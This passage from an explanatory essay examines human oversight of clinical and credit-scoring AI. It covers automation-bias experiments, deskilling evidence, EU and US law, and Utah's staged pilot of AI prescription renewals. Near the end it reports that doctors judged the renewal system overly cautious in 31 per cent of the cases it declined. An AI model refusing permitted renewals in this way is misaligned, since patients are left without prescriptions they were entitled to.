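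When conditions change, such as when a hospital gets a new scanner or a different mix of patients, overseers need to check a sample of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Its AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5, and routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor at the bedside can spot an absurd warning but sees too few cases to notice that warnings in general have become less reliable.

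Suppose software handles 10,000 cases a month and its error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Someone who checks a random 500 cases against what later happened to the patients will find about 15 errors instead of the usual five, too large a rise to be chance. But the check doesn't help patients outside the sample, so about 285 errors would still get through that month.

People also want someone to answer for a decision, by explaining what went wrong, fixing it and accepting blame where it is due. That person does not need to have reviewed the case. A manager who chose the software and could have switched it off is often a better candidate than a doctor who approved hundreds of its outputs that day.

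The right to object requires a human reviewer only when someone objects. People must also know that software affected the decision and have some idea of why it was made, and the reviewer must be able to reconsider the case from the start and change the result. So of these reasons, only preventing rare failures can require a person on every case.

### A radiologist with 30 seconds per scan

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must have enough power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see when and how to act, enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and intentions that fit the role. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

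A radiologist who spends eight hours a day checking software's readings of mammograms, at 30 seconds each, gets through 960 scans. That pace is realistic. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, gives median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds in an experiment with a commercial AI tool. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses a fifth of those cancers, about one of the 960 scans will contain a cancer the software missed.

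The radiologist has the power to call any woman back for more tests, but accepting the software's reading may take one click, while overruling it takes a written justification and the time meant for several other scans. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have to justify an override may accept a wrong output.

*Knowledge* is a bigger problem. In half a minute, a radiologist has little time to compare earlier scans or read the patient's history. The software also gives no sign when it misses a cancer, so the radiologist cannot tell which of the 960 scans to spend five minutes on.

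*Self-control* includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless cars, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A radiologist who finds one error in 960 scans is in much the same position.

The radiologist may have good intentions, but a hospital that pays by the scan or ranks its staff by speed gives them a reason not to slow down. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict when the same person uses a system for their own work and is also supposed to oversee it.

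This radiologist clearly meets only the condition of power, mostly because of how the hospital designed the job. An explanation from the software could add to the radiologist's knowledge, but reading it would take some of the 30 seconds.

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a hospital cannot make a radiologist responsible for a missed cancer just by requiring a signature. Much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the pace. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for failures they had little control over. A court might still hold the radiologist liable, and Sterz and colleagues caution that their account is not a definition of legal responsibility.

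### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. It is one cause of over-reliance and becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because checking a system that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

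| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody rated the same images without a suggestion, and some of the 12 images may have been harder, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop the suggestions caused. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and radiologists might be even less watchful if errors were rarer.

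In an experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, reported by AuntMinnie, ten readers judged 60 mammograms without assistance and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when using it.

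The readers coped better with false alarms. On 14 healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. This suggests that a missing mark is more dangerous than a wrong one, because a wrong mark at least shows the reader where to look. But the readers recalled fewer women in both groups of images, so part of the improvement may reflect a greater reluctance to recall anyone. The study was small, and the researchers had selected unusually difficult cases.

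Expertise seems to offer some protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked at brain scans that an AI tool had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as normal without the tool and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as normal both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

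Warning people about automation bias may not prevent it. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Losing the skill to notice

An overseer who relies on the software every day may gradually lose the ability to do the work without it and to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The uncertainty range for this six-point drop is about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

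This was a before-and-after comparison, and more than the doctors' skill may have changed. The number of colonoscopies, including those performed with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were probably busier. Their detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the tool arrived. That is odd, because similar tools raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one randomised trial in Sánchez's review and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in another. The patients or the working conditions had probably changed too, and if so, loss of skill explains only part of the drop. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

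A hospital could check whether this is happening to its own staff by having them work without the tool on randomly chosen days and tracking the results. Those days might also help staff keep their skills. Trainees are a separate problem, because someone who has always worked with the tool may never acquire those skills.

### Oversight in name only

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published a critique of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Worse, in his view, requiring a human makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the human's presence reassures the public. The requirement also shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the front-line employee.

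The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives examples of human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and could overrule the algorithm, but in practice they often followed it. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

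Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and that people can oversee it, and the public would have a say. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight mixed, since operators did catch a system's errors in some studies. This weakens Green's claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms but supports his remedy, because if oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency needs to find out whether it works in its own.

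Holzinger has also become more doubtful. In 2017 he and his colleagues held that a professional must be able to retrace how a system reached its result. In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, a 2024 editorial for a biotechnology journal, he and his co-authors concede that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts. They hope to preserve safety and accountability through "strategic interventions", in which people and AI work together at selected points.

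### Designing oversight and testing it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by 20 researchers from several disciplines, argues that oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately and measure it. The paper judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature on every report does not by itself count as effective oversight. It also divides the work into layers. In its example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the software's errors on individual patients, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance over time. Compliance staff can require the developer to retrain it.

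This division suits the different reasons for involving a person. The radiologist no longer has to detect a slow decline by looking at one scan at a time, and the safety officers have the aggregate figures they need. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template, but no trial showing that hospitals using them harm fewer patients.

A hospital could directly test how often its radiologists catch cancers that the software misses. Airports run a similar test on their screeners by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital could mix in old mammograms with cancers that the software is known to have missed, and count how many the radiologists catch. If they catch 20 of 50, the true rate probably lies between 26 and 55 per cent. That range is wide, but the hospital would learn that its safeguard stops roughly half of these errors at best. The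 test may overestimate the radiologists' usual performance, because planting errors makes them more common, which may make the radiologists more alert.

The hospital also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers overrule. Even if these slightly outnumber the errors that reviewers correct, reviewing could still be worthwhile, provided the corrections prevent missed cancers and the reviewers' mistakes cause only extra tests.

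### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law therefore allows some high-stakes decisions to be made without a human reviewer, provided the person can appeal.

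Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a bank to avoid the article by having an employee approve every decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, after a bank refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers a score that a human nearly always follows. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors approve almost everything its software recommends, but the Court ruled only on credit scoring.

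In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a person affected by an automated decision can ask to know. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A counterfactual explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data could be enough, but a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

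When Holzinger appealed to data-protection law in 2017, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people any right to an explanation. The 2025 ruling settles much of that dispute in his favour. The explanation must cover what the company actually did with the data, so a plausible but unfaithful account should not satisfy the law. A counterfactual meets this requirement more easily than a heat map or a list of important features, because the company can check it by running the model again.

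The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and tools for scoring credit or triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to confirm each output, except in certain uses of biometric identification.

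These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Data Protection Report (2026), providers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

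One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore still have no agreed measure of effective oversight, and Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. It covers stand-alone high-risk systems but not AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device. A rejected borrower could therefore use it, but a patient whose scan was misread by a certified device could not. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but Article 86 depends on which systems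 are classed as high-risk, so it may be of little use until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

### Decision support and autonomous systems in the United States

In US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that gives recommendations to health professionals depends partly on whether they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. If they can, and so need not rely primarily on the software, it is not a medical device, provided it meets other conditions such as not analysing medical images. The FDA's 2022 guidance expected such software to give a list of options. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, and it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

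A company that discloses the reasons for its software's recommendations can avoid having to show the FDA that the software works. This makes sense only if doctors use those reasons to reject bad advice, and the experiments on explanations gave little evidence that they do. A doctor with 30 seconds may have the legally required opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation but not enough time to do it.

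The FDA has also allowed software that works without a specialist's review, including, since 2018, a system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Sánchez cites the trial behind it, which tested 900 people with diabetes. The system correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without the eye disease and detected 87.2 per cent of cases, missing about one in eight. But the task is narrow, a positive result sends the patient to a specialist, and regular screening gives the software another chance to find what it missed.

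In January 2026 Utah agreed to test a more ambitious arrangement, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled substances.

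The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) removes the doctor in stages:

| Phase | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| One: first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three: everyone else | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent |

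Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage, and the system must refer complicated cases to one. The draft makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring the system and leaves injured patients free to sue the company, so the company remains answerable even when no doctor has seen the case.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected partly because it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not justify the third, in which most renewals would have no such review.

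About three months into Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28 per cent, and the doctors thought it overly cautious in 31 per cent of those. By October, the state had added pilots with three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

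The agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. They were judging decisions the system had already made, as the radiologists were when they went wrong. They also relied on information the system had collected, so if it had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have noticed the omission.

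The samples are also small for judging how often rare failures happen. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it could still be as high as 0.24 per cent. Patients would seldom appeal against dangerous renewals, because they would have got the drug they asked for. Before moving to sampling, the state could have independent doctors interview some of the patients and decide on their renewals without seeing the system's answer.
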